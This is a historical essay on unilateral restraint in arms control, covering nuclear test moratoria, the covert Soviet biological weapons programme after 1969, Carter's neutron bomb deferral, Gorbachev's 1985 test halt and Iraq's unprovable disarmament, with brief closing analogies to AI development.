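### The halt since the 1990s

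The Soviet Union again stopped testing on its own from 1985 to 1987, then resumed. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The United States has now gone 34 years without a nuclear test, compared with not quite three years in the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1992, but none of them has done so since 2017.

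The 1996 treaty has 188 signatories but has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers' halt to testing is still legally voluntary, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), reported that American policy had put it in doubt.

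Governments today can detect each other's nuclear tests much better than Eisenhower and Khrushchev could. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's international monitoring system already works better than the negotiators expected. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so very small explosions remain hard to verify. Critics of the 1958 moratorium had elaborate theories about how countries might evade it, and evasion is still a concern. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic evidence inconclusive. American researchers have since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large cavity muffles the blast (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By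 Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons, and that later statements by senior officials didn't clarify what Trump meant. As of September 2026, the government had taken no active steps towards a test explosion that year, according to the Arms Control Association. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested (Vedomosti, *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026).

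Ulyanov's position closely resembles the Soviet pledge of August 1959. Conditional promises like these can keep a halt going for decades, but they also let a country end it over a false or unprovable accusation. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other monitor their small underground experiments with radiation detectors. In 2026 the Arms Control Association was still urging the nuclear powers to agree on such measures.

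## Restraint exploited in secret: biological weapons after 1969

The Soviet Union ended its nuclear test moratorium publicly but secretly broke the ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades. Few people outside Russia now dispute this. It is harder to say whether Soviet leaders believed the United States had really stopped its own program, and whether the American decision much affected what they did.

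### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Soon after taking office in 1969, Nixon ordered a study of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. He explained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the policy had not been reviewed in over 15 years and that the programmes lacked direction.

There were two main arguments for renouncing germ weapons. The first was that the United States could already deter or answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so a second weapon of mass killing, with effects that were hard to predict, added little. The second came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, in a September 1969 memorandum to his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. According to The New York Review of Books, Meselson warned that an American programme would pioneer a technology that would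 leak, and that other states could then copy it. A country with a large nuclear arsenal has a lot to lose if a cheaper way to kill on that scale becomes common.

According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American offensive biological weapons programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort when Nixon ended it. The United States therefore gave up weapons that worked. But those weapons would have been worth far more to a country without nuclear weapons, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

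In a top-secret order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger set out the decisions and told the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal, according to Zilinskas, and the government began turning former weapons buildings into cancer laboratories.

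The order also allowed research into the offensive side of biological weapons where this was necessary to work out a defence. This exception was sensible, but it meant that some permitted American work could look much like the work Nixon had just banned. The order also required the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to keep monitoring other countries' biological weapons programmes, and the agency did this rather poorly.

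### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft treaty that Nixon supported would have banned biological weapons and research on them, and it provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the verification provision when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg told Congress. The United States therefore shares the blame for the treaty's lack of verification.

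The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

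Inspectors would have had difficulty verifying compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and expertise it could use for weapons. Members of the convention still spent much of the 1990s negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### The programme behind the treaty

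The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s some officials in its defence ministry thought the programme was making no progress. They also saw no need for it, since Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

Zilinskas credits two men with reviving the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Former colleagues said he had little interest in weapons. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the party would not fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and wanted to save it from its critics.

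A secret Soviet edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work but answered to the General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so Biopreparat's cover was believable.

The whole programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, by Leitenberg's count, spread across the defence, agriculture and health ministries as well as Biopreparat. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that it employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Many of them only partly understood its purpose. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only about 30 had the clearance to be told officially that the work was offensive. Pravda reported that the convention had come into force but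 did not print the articles containing the ban.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological site. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations both protested, and Soviet diplomats replied that such complaints were damaging the Biological Weapons Convention. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* reported that analysts had seen no reduction in Soviet offensive activity since the convention took effect.

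They were right, but their evidence was poor. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012 after more than a decade of interviews, judged American intelligence in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Defection and denial

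The secret began to come out in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and argued over how to respond. Hoffman (2010) published their internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed to tell the West that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and to exchange some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier denials that it had ever had biological weapons. Even a partial admission would have exposed those denials as lies. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording the next day.

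The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme the following day. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled that when he brought Karpov the official reply, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme, without success.

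Western experts finally visited some of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts continued to lie, but the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. They learned something even from limited access to a few sites with good cover stories, so the negotiators of 1971 gave up more than they may have realised when they dropped inspections.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and issued a decree in April to end it. Russian diplomats then told the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree. The Spectator (1993) reported evidence that the deceit continued. In September 1992 Russia had promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites. But its negotiators insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and demanded visits to American military medical laboratories abroad in return. The talks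 petered out in 1996.

American and European aid programmes later gave outsiders access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which had moved to civilian work. The defence ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed to them, so outsiders cannot say whether or when all the offensive work ended. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, the government again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

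### What Moscow thought the Americans were doing

Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all attended briefings on the American threat by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The speakers said that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may well have believed it.

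Soviet officials also saw former American weapons buildings for themselves. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through them. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. He may have suspected a trick, or he may have been protecting his government's position. He could learn from the visit only that the work had stopped there, which was consistent with the account circulating in Moscow that the Pentagon had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities.

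Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably used this argument to win over doubters on the General Staff. It was almost impossible to disprove, because America had a large biotechnology industry and many university laboratories. Soviet officers also tended to assume that Americans worked the way they did. In the Soviet Union, an article about a new kind of weapon almost always meant that the government approved of it, so the officers could easily mistake speculation in an American military journal for policy.

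Two retired Soviet generals made the accusation publicly in 1977, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had long worked on "genetic weapons". But their two examples came from American budget documents of 1963 and 1970 and concerned research in the 1960s. Even if the generals described that research correctly, it could not show that the United States had continued such work after Nixon's announcement.

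Senior Soviet officials probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas is confident that senior intelligence officials had seen enough raw reporting to know this, though he infers it from their access and has no documents to prove it. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described his government's conduct over the treaty as plain cynicism.

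Belief in Nixon's renunciation therefore seems to have varied with rank and access, and Moscow may never have had a single opinion on it. Scientists and some generals may have sincerely thought that the Americans were cheating, while those who supplied the threat reports had reason to know that the evidence was weak. Brezhnev's view is unclear. He took little interest in military detail and left most such decisions to the defence ministry, so the reports he received came largely from people who wanted the programme. Gorbachev told Western leaders that he had heard the United States had biological weapons.

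### The American deception

American agencies made matters worse by telling Moscow the false story, described earlier, that the offensive programme continued, which implied that the president was lying. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and they added this claim after November 1969. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

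In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and a historian of the Cold War, described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and other channels passed on the false story. He suggested that the operation may have contributed to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify work on biological weapons.

The dates don't fit very well. If the messages stopped in mid-1971, that was about 18 months before the decision Garthoff had in mind. The messages do overlap with the period when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case for the expansion, which the leadership approved at the end of 1971. It is more plausible that the messages influenced that earlier decision, but overlapping dates alone can't establish that they did.

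Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book. They suggested that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and led Moscow to massively expand one part of the programme. This is compatible with Leitenberg's view that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention, because a false report might persuade a government to enlarge one project in a programme it would have had anyway.

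Leitenberg is probably right about the main decision, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov both had strong motives that didn't depend on Polyakov. But his evidence is limited. None of the former officials or scientists interviewed had heard of the American messages, yet very few people had access to the original deliberations, and the papers from 1971 are still secret. Ovchinnikov died in 1988 and Smirnov in 1989, before historians could question them.

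### Did the Soviet Union exploit American restraint?

The Soviet Union clearly violated the convention, but that alone doesn't show that it was responding to Nixon's announcement. It might have built the same programme anyway.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet programme would have expanded even if the United States had not ended its own. Soviet germ weapons predated the American decision by four decades. Soviet biologists needed money, and the armed forces were keen to copy almost any new Western military technology. If the American programme had continued, Smirnov could have pointed to a real threat instead of an invented one. The six factors Zilinskas names behind the expansion include the existing programme, the biologists' lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China, but not the end of the American programme.

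Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision could have strengthened the officials in Moscow who thought germ weapons were useless to a nuclear power, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. Those officials lost the argument, but the possibility that Nixon's decision helped them is a reason to doubt that American restraint made the Soviet programme larger.

American restraint made the secret Soviet programme more valuable. Once other countries had given up biological weapons, the Soviet Union could hope for a monopoly, and rivals who trusted the treaty would put less effort into defending themselves. The New York Review of Books describes the convention as an excellent opportunity that the Soviet authorities seized. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of surprising the United States with weapons it did not know about was central to the military case for the programme. It is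 therefore fair to say that Moscow exploited the treaty, but not that Nixon's restraint caused the programme.

The United States does not seem to have ended up much worse off for stopping. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons during the Cold War. American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack of any kind, and American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Western Europe and China were more exposed, and Zilinskas judges that the NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend themselves. But the convention allowed the better intelligence and medical defences they needed.

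Meselson's warning about leaks also looks right in hindsight. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and American defence officials had been careless about what they published. If the United States had continued its programme, it would probably have given Moscow more to copy.

This reassuring result depends heavily on the technology. The Soviet deception did the United States little harm because Nixon had given up a weapon the country hardly needed. A government that stopped developing a decisive technology, and had no other means of deterrence, might not survive a similar deception. The case therefore offers little reassurance to people who think advanced AI will be decisive.

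### A success for two decades

Until the early 1990s, the ban on biological weapons could seem like an arms control success. The Sverdlovsk outbreak raised doubts, but some Western scientists found Moscow's innocent explanation plausible. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the discovery of the Soviet programme's full scale to the defections of Pasechnik in 1989 and Alibek in 1992.

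Western governments also delayed correcting the record. President George H. W. Bush did not raise Pasechnik's reports when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, and the American and British ambassadors protested privately the following May. Both governments wanted to settle the matter quietly to avoid weakening Gorbachev, whose cooperation they needed on Germany and other issues. Their reasons were good, but for more than two years the deceived governments helped keep the deception from the public.

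The case kept its good reputation even after the Soviet violations became public. In *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, written for the Richard Nixon Foundation, Byron (2012) cited the convention that followed the renunciation as evidence that it had the desired effect. That same month, newspapers were reporting on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 890-page history of how the Soviet Union had violated the convention.

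Byron is right if the test is whether Nixon got his treaty. The American renunciation has also lasted, and the convention is still in force. This probably explains why lists of successes, including Aguirre's, still include the episode even though the Soviet Union, the most important other party, cheated from the start. A president's televised announcement and a treaty are easy to remember and cite, while the Soviet decision of 1971 is still a state secret.

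## Restraint unreturned or disbelieved: the neutron bomb and other cases

After Nixon gave up germ weapons, the Soviet Union at least pretended to do the same. In April 1978, when Carter put off production of the neutron bomb and asked for Soviet restraint, Moscow called his decision a tactic and went on deploying new missiles that could hit Western Europe. But Carter never specified what he wanted in exchange, and he dismissed the offer Moscow made in reply, so the episode is not simply a case of a rival accepting a concession and offering nothing in return.

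### The neutron bomb

The United States planned to fit the neutron bomb, or enhanced radiation weapon, to the short-range Lance missile and to 8-inch artillery shells, for use against Soviet tanks invading West Germany. Its radiation would kill crews inside their tanks, and its relatively small blast would spare more of the surrounding towns. Supporters thought this made NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons more believable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense*, published that May. Critics replied that a more controllable weapon would tempt commanders to use it early, making nuclear war more likely.

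The Washington Post revealed the programme in June 1977, and Carter admitted that he had not known about it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* reports that the uproar kept the weapon in the news almost constantly into 1978. Newspapers described it as a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of thought.

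The Soviet Union encouraged the protests. In December 1977 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that both sides renounce the weapon. On 5 January 1978 he wrote to Carter about it, and he also urged other NATO governments by letter to resist deployment. In Hansard's *Nuclear warheads*, a British member of parliament asks ministers not to bow to this sort of pressure. The Soviet government at first supplied the letter to Carter only in English, with the phrase "respond in kind". American officials later obtained the Russian text, which did not contain that phrase, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*. In February, Brezhnev listed the neutron bomb among the obstacles to better relations, according to a footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Informal Notes on a Meeting*.

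Meanwhile, American and allied officials had worked out how to use the neutron bomb as a bargaining chip. They had considered trading it for a cut in Soviet tanks, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. By early 1978 they had settled on the SS-20, a new mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory. The United States would announce production of the bomb, and NATO would offer not to deploy it if Moscow gave up the SS-20. If talks failed within about two years, NATO would deploy it.

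NATO was due to take up this plan on 20 March 1978, but Carter called it off at the last moment. He did not want to build such an unpopular weapon unless the allies said openly that they would accept it. Most of them preferred to let him decide first. In *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that April, the journalist Richard Burt agreed that Carter's insistence on having everything in the open had caused the problem.

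Carter at first leaned towards cancelling the weapon. When the news leaked, allies and members of Congress protested, though sixty-two congressmen who opposed the weapon wrote to ask him to stand firm. On 7 April he deferred the final decision. Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, said that it would depend partly on how much restraint the Soviet Union showed in its conventional and nuclear weapons programmes and in deploying forces that threatened the United States and Western Europe. In the same statement he ordered the Pentagon to modernise the Lance warhead and the 8-inch shell so that the enhanced radiation parts could be added later.

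### The anger in Bonn

Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had spent months persuading his reluctant party to tolerate the weapon. He learned of Carter's change of mind from the American envoy Warren Christopher at the end of March. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* contains Christopher's account of the meeting. Schmidt politely put on record that the retreat was not his doing. He said he would not question the president's judgement, but he wanted Carter to be fully conscious that Bonn had agreed with Washington on both substance and procedure before 20 March.

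The West German press was less polite. *Der Spiegel* ran an article on the "unpredictable Jimmy Carter" and another about a front against the "religious day-dreamer". A senior official in Bonn telephoned the American embassy to deny that the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had used that phrase, according to notes to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The memorandum covers a friendly call between Carter and Schmidt, but the neutron bomb episode did lasting harm to their relationship.

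Writers who study restraint tend to ask only how the rival responded. Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb hurt him with his allies more than it helped him with the Soviet Union, because the allies had already taken political risks to support the weapon. Their anger also weakened the deferral as a message to Moscow, since it made Carter look indecisive and made it hard to convince anyone that he was making a considered offer.

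### What Moscow was asked to match

The offers that the two sides made or prepared over these two years differed greatly in how much they specified.

| Offer | What its author would forgo | What it asked in return |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, December 1977 | Neutron weapons | The same from the United States |
| NATO plan, March 1978 (dropped) | Deployment of the neutron bomb | No SS-20 missiles |
| Carter, 7 April 1978 | Production of the neutron bomb, for now | Unspecified "restraint" |
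| Brezhnev, 25 April 1978 | Production of neutron weapons | Continued American deferral |
| NATO, December 1979 | Some or all of 572 new missiles in Europe | Limits on the SS-20 |

Carter's offer is the only one in the table that a rival could not have accepted, because it named no weapon, number or date. The Heritage Foundation complained that the offer depended on "some unspecified reciprocal restraint". If the Soviet Union had withdrawn a tank division or slowed its missile deployments by a tenth, nobody in Moscow could have known whether that was enough, and Carter might not have either.

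In Moscow's first reaction, the Soviet news agency Tass said that Carter had not renounced the weapon and only wanted to create a climate in Western Europe favourable to deploying it later, according to *Moscow* (1978), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. On this view the deferral was a bargaining move, but other communists saw it as a retreat under pressure. János Berecz, who ran the Hungarian party's international department, later called the campaign against the neutron bomb one of the most successful since the Second World War. Some Western observers also saw a retreat, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report cited a headline that read "Carter gives in to Brezhnev". Hardly anyone in Moscow publicly described the deferral as a concession deserving something in return.

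Tass had an obvious motive to deny Carter credit, so its commentary is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders privately thought. They probably saw his decision mainly as a retreat, because he backed away from the weapon after they had campaigned against it for months, and he attached the condition about Soviet restraint only at the end.

Brezhnev did respond, though, saying on 25 April that the Soviet Union would not begin producing neutron weapons as long as the United States did not. In form, this was exact reciprocation. Carter answered the same day that it meant nothing, because the weapon was designed to stop a large force of attacking tanks and only the Soviet Union had one. He was right. Judged by the standard in his own statement, which was restraint in Soviet forces that threatened Western Europe, Carter got nothing, and SS-20 deployments continued. A scholar coding the case could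 therefore record that the Soviet Union matched the deferral or ignored it, depending on whether matching means giving up the same weapon or something of similar value.

Part of what Tass had said soon proved true. In October 1978 Carter approved production of the components that would turn ordinary Lance and 8-inch warheads into neutron weapons. In March 1980 he remarked that the United States was "still building the neutron bomb", according to Viola's (2015) doctoral dissertation, which is based on declassified papers. Ronald Reagan had called the weapon potentially "the ideal deterrent" in April 1978, according to Biddle's *Neutron Bomb* (1981). As president he ordered complete weapons in August 1981 but kept them in storage in the United States. They never went to Europe, and the Lance warheads and artillery shells were among the types that George H. W. Bush gave up in 1991.

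Production in 1981 broke no promise, since Carter had only deferred the decision. There is also little sign that he had planned it all along. Viola rejects the two usual explanations for the deferral, Carter's moral qualms and European resistance to hosting the weapon. He argues that Carter thought the weapon's political disadvantages outweighed its military advantages, but had let contradictory ideas interfere with his policy before he decided. The announcement of a deferral was consistent with either indecision or a hidden plan to produce the weapon later, and Moscow had no particular reason to assume indecision.

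NATO was clearer about what it wanted in December 1979, when it announced that it would deploy new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and offered to negotiate limits on them and the SS-20 in the meantime. Some of the diplomats interviewed by ADST thought the neutron bomb affair had influenced that decision, because the alliance needed to show that it could agree on something. Although the Soviet Union knew what NATO wanted this time, it still took eight years, the arrival of the American missiles and a new Soviet leader to produce the INF Treaty.

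### Gorbachev's test moratorium

That new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made a much clearer offer. On 29 July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. Washington knew exactly what it had to do to reciprocate, and its compliance would have been easy to see.

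The United States refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium and tested more than 20 times while it lasted. Gorbachev still extended it repeatedly, including after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. In December 1986 his government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February, nearly 19 months after the moratorium began. The moratorium ended on the terms his government had announced, unlike the one Khrushchev ended in 1961.

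Reagan's officials gave several reasons for dismissing the Soviet moratorium. They argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause, which was also the American complaint in 1958. They also cited verification. Washington suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty, and it wanted better ways to measure explosions before discussing a ban. On the day Gorbachev announced the moratorium, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test. Officials also argued that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, to check old warheads and develop new ones.

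The complaint about timing was fair in August 1985, but it became less convincing with every month that the Soviet Union refrained from testing while American designers kept learning from their own tests. A halt that does a weapons program no harm in five months may set it back considerably after 18. The verification argument also weakened. In July 1986 American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began installing instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet negotiators had refused this kind of access for decades. The instruments could not have detected every small explosion, but their presence showed that the Soviet position on inspection had changed.

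The United States declined to match the moratorium mainly because it needed to test. It had new missile warheads to finish, and its weapons laboratories were using underground explosions to study an X-ray laser for Reagan's planned missile defences. It would have needed those tests even if everyone in Washington had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere. Greater transparency from Moscow would have removed the other American objections, but it wouldn't have stopped the testing. The moratorium is therefore a good example of restraint that a rival declined to match, but weak evidence that rivals can't recognise sincerity.

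It did persuade some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union also held off. The House dropped the measure in October to avoid undercutting Reagan just before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

The later effects are harder to judge. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site. The resulting verification rules allowed the United States to ratify the 1974 treaty in 1990. Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. In 1992, when Russia and France had already paused their tests, Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American testing, and the United States has not tested since.

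The 1985 moratorium may have helped by giving American opponents of testing a Soviet example to cite and by getting foreign instruments into Kazakhstan. But the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 did far more to weaken the case for new American warheads. A researcher judging the moratorium in 1987 would have called it a failure, while one judging it in 1993 might have called it an early step towards success but would have had trouble showing how much it contributed.

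### How Iraq disarmed and could not prove it

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Because Iraq did not choose restraint freely, the case offers little evidence about why states hold back. It is useful as an example of disbelieved restraint, since Iraq got rid of nearly all the banned weapons but could not convince others that it had.

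Saddam Hussein's government at first declared 48 operational missiles, kept back 85, and declared none of its biological weapons, according to an inspectors' account posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. When the inspections proved unexpectedly thorough, he ordered his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to destroy large numbers of the undeclared weapons in July 1991. Iraq did not invite the inspectors because it wanted to hide that it had ever kept the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that this secret destruction, and the failure to document it, greatly complicated verification and prolonged the sanctions. A presidential adviser, Amir al-Sa'adi, compared the damage to that of invading Kuwait.

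Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992. Its teams had blown up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert, or melted them down. In a letter of November 1997, Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Inspectors could dig up fragments and compare them with what Iraq had bought and built, but the totals never fully matched. They could not tell from an empty bunker whether a missing warhead had been destroyed or hidden.

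The Iraqis made things worse by inventing evidence. They moved pieces of destroyed weapons around the sites. They produced a document to show that 15 special warheads had been at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. They also said that they had destroyed some missile launchers in July, and coached witnesses in this false story for six years. When photographs contradicted it, they changed the date to October. The inspectors found other Iraqi accounts to be correct, but the forgeries made those accounts much less credible.

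Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials feared what he would reveal, so they took boxes of weapons documents to his chicken farm and led the chief inspector to them, as though Kamil alone had hidden them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had recently thrown dirt over them. Iraq regarded the handover as a gesture of goodwill, but the inspectors took it as proof that the leadership had organised a large deception. They turned to more intrusive searches for documents, including at sites linked to the most senior officials.

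In January 2006 CIA analysts wrote a secret review of how they had got this wrong, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained after waiting almost six years. The analysts judged that Iraq had adopted a policy of disclosure after Kamil's defection. In passages that Time published, they described "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness that had gone undetected and had instead seemed to confirm that Iraq would conceal banned programmes. They also admitted, in an extract quoted by the National Security Archive (2013), that most of Iraq's statements were true by late 1995.

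The disclosures backfired because each one revealed an earlier lie. Iraq truthfully admitted making biological weapons, but the admission also showed that it could hide a whole programme from inspectors for four years. Analysts reasonably asked what else it was hiding. New revelations "reinvigorated the hunt", according to the CIA review quoted in LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread*. The added scrutiny convinced Iraqi leaders that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions, so they cooperated less. The CIA analysts had an interest in blaming Iraqi deceit, because it made their own mistake look more forgivable. But the Iraq Survey Group, which interviewed Iraqi officials and searched the sites, describes the same spiral.

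Iraq also kept secrets unrelated to current weapons. Its security services hid papers about Saddam's family and movements. Officials refused to hand over an air force document on chemical weapons used in the war with Iran because they feared Iran would demand compensation. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that fear of Iran was a main reason for his evasions about weapons. He wanted the inspectors to believe he had disarmed and Iran to remain unsure, but this was unlikely to work because both were watching the same behaviour.

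In the autumn of 2002 Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" Even the minister in charge of military industry began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, since the Americans seemed so certain. Inspectors returned that November and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites without finding stockpiles. They left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war.

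Iraq's compliance was real, but it doesn't fully qualify as sincere restraint. Several former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam meant to resume weapons programmes once sanctions ended, though one of his science advisers, who expected the same, had never heard him say so explicitly. Iraq had also built 76 missiles that slightly exceeded the range limit. Western governments may therefore have been roughly right about Saddam's intentions, although they were wrong about the weapons Iraq had.

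Good records might not have prevented the war. The United States had made regime change in Iraq its official policy in 1998, and in July 2002 the head of British foreign intelligence reported from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Records would have helped most in the early 1990s, when the Security Council was still debating whether to lift sanctions, because a verified warhead count could have strengthened Iraq's case.

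Iran later presented a similar puzzle. In 2012 satellite images showed workers clearing soil at Parchin, a military base that international inspectors wanted to visit. Jim Walsh, a security specialist at MIT, thought Iran was removing traces of a weapons programme it had already shut down, according to LobeLog. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran's organised weapons work had ended in 2003, which fits Walsh's explanation. But cleaning up after an old programme looks very much like concealing a current one, and inspectors can't be expected to assume that the programme has ended.

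### Three ways restraint goes unanswered

Restraint failed to win over a rival in the cases of the neutron bomb, the 1985 moratorium and Iraq, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one would not have helped in another. A list of precedents might record only that all three failed.

Carter's offer was ambiguous. He could have improved it with little downside by naming the SS-20, as the abandoned NATO plan did. Moscow might well have refused, but that would have been informative. Silence after a vague request is very weak evidence about a rival's intentions, because even a willing rival might not know what to do.

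Gorbachev's offer was clear, but Washington wanted to keep testing and dismissed it. Better wording would not have helped, and better verification would have helped only a little. This sort of failure ends when the rival's interests change, or when people inside the rival country gain enough influence to change its policy. An actor considering restraint should ask beforehand whether its rival would stop even if it fully believed the offer. If not, the restraint has to be worth keeping even if the rival does not return it.

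Iraq had largely complied but could not prove it. In such cases, outsiders have to witness the destruction as it happens. Inspectors at the pits in July 1991 could have settled in days questions that later inspectors argued about for years. An AI company that deleted a dangerous model and its training records without outside witnesses would be in much the same position, particularly if it had misled regulators before.

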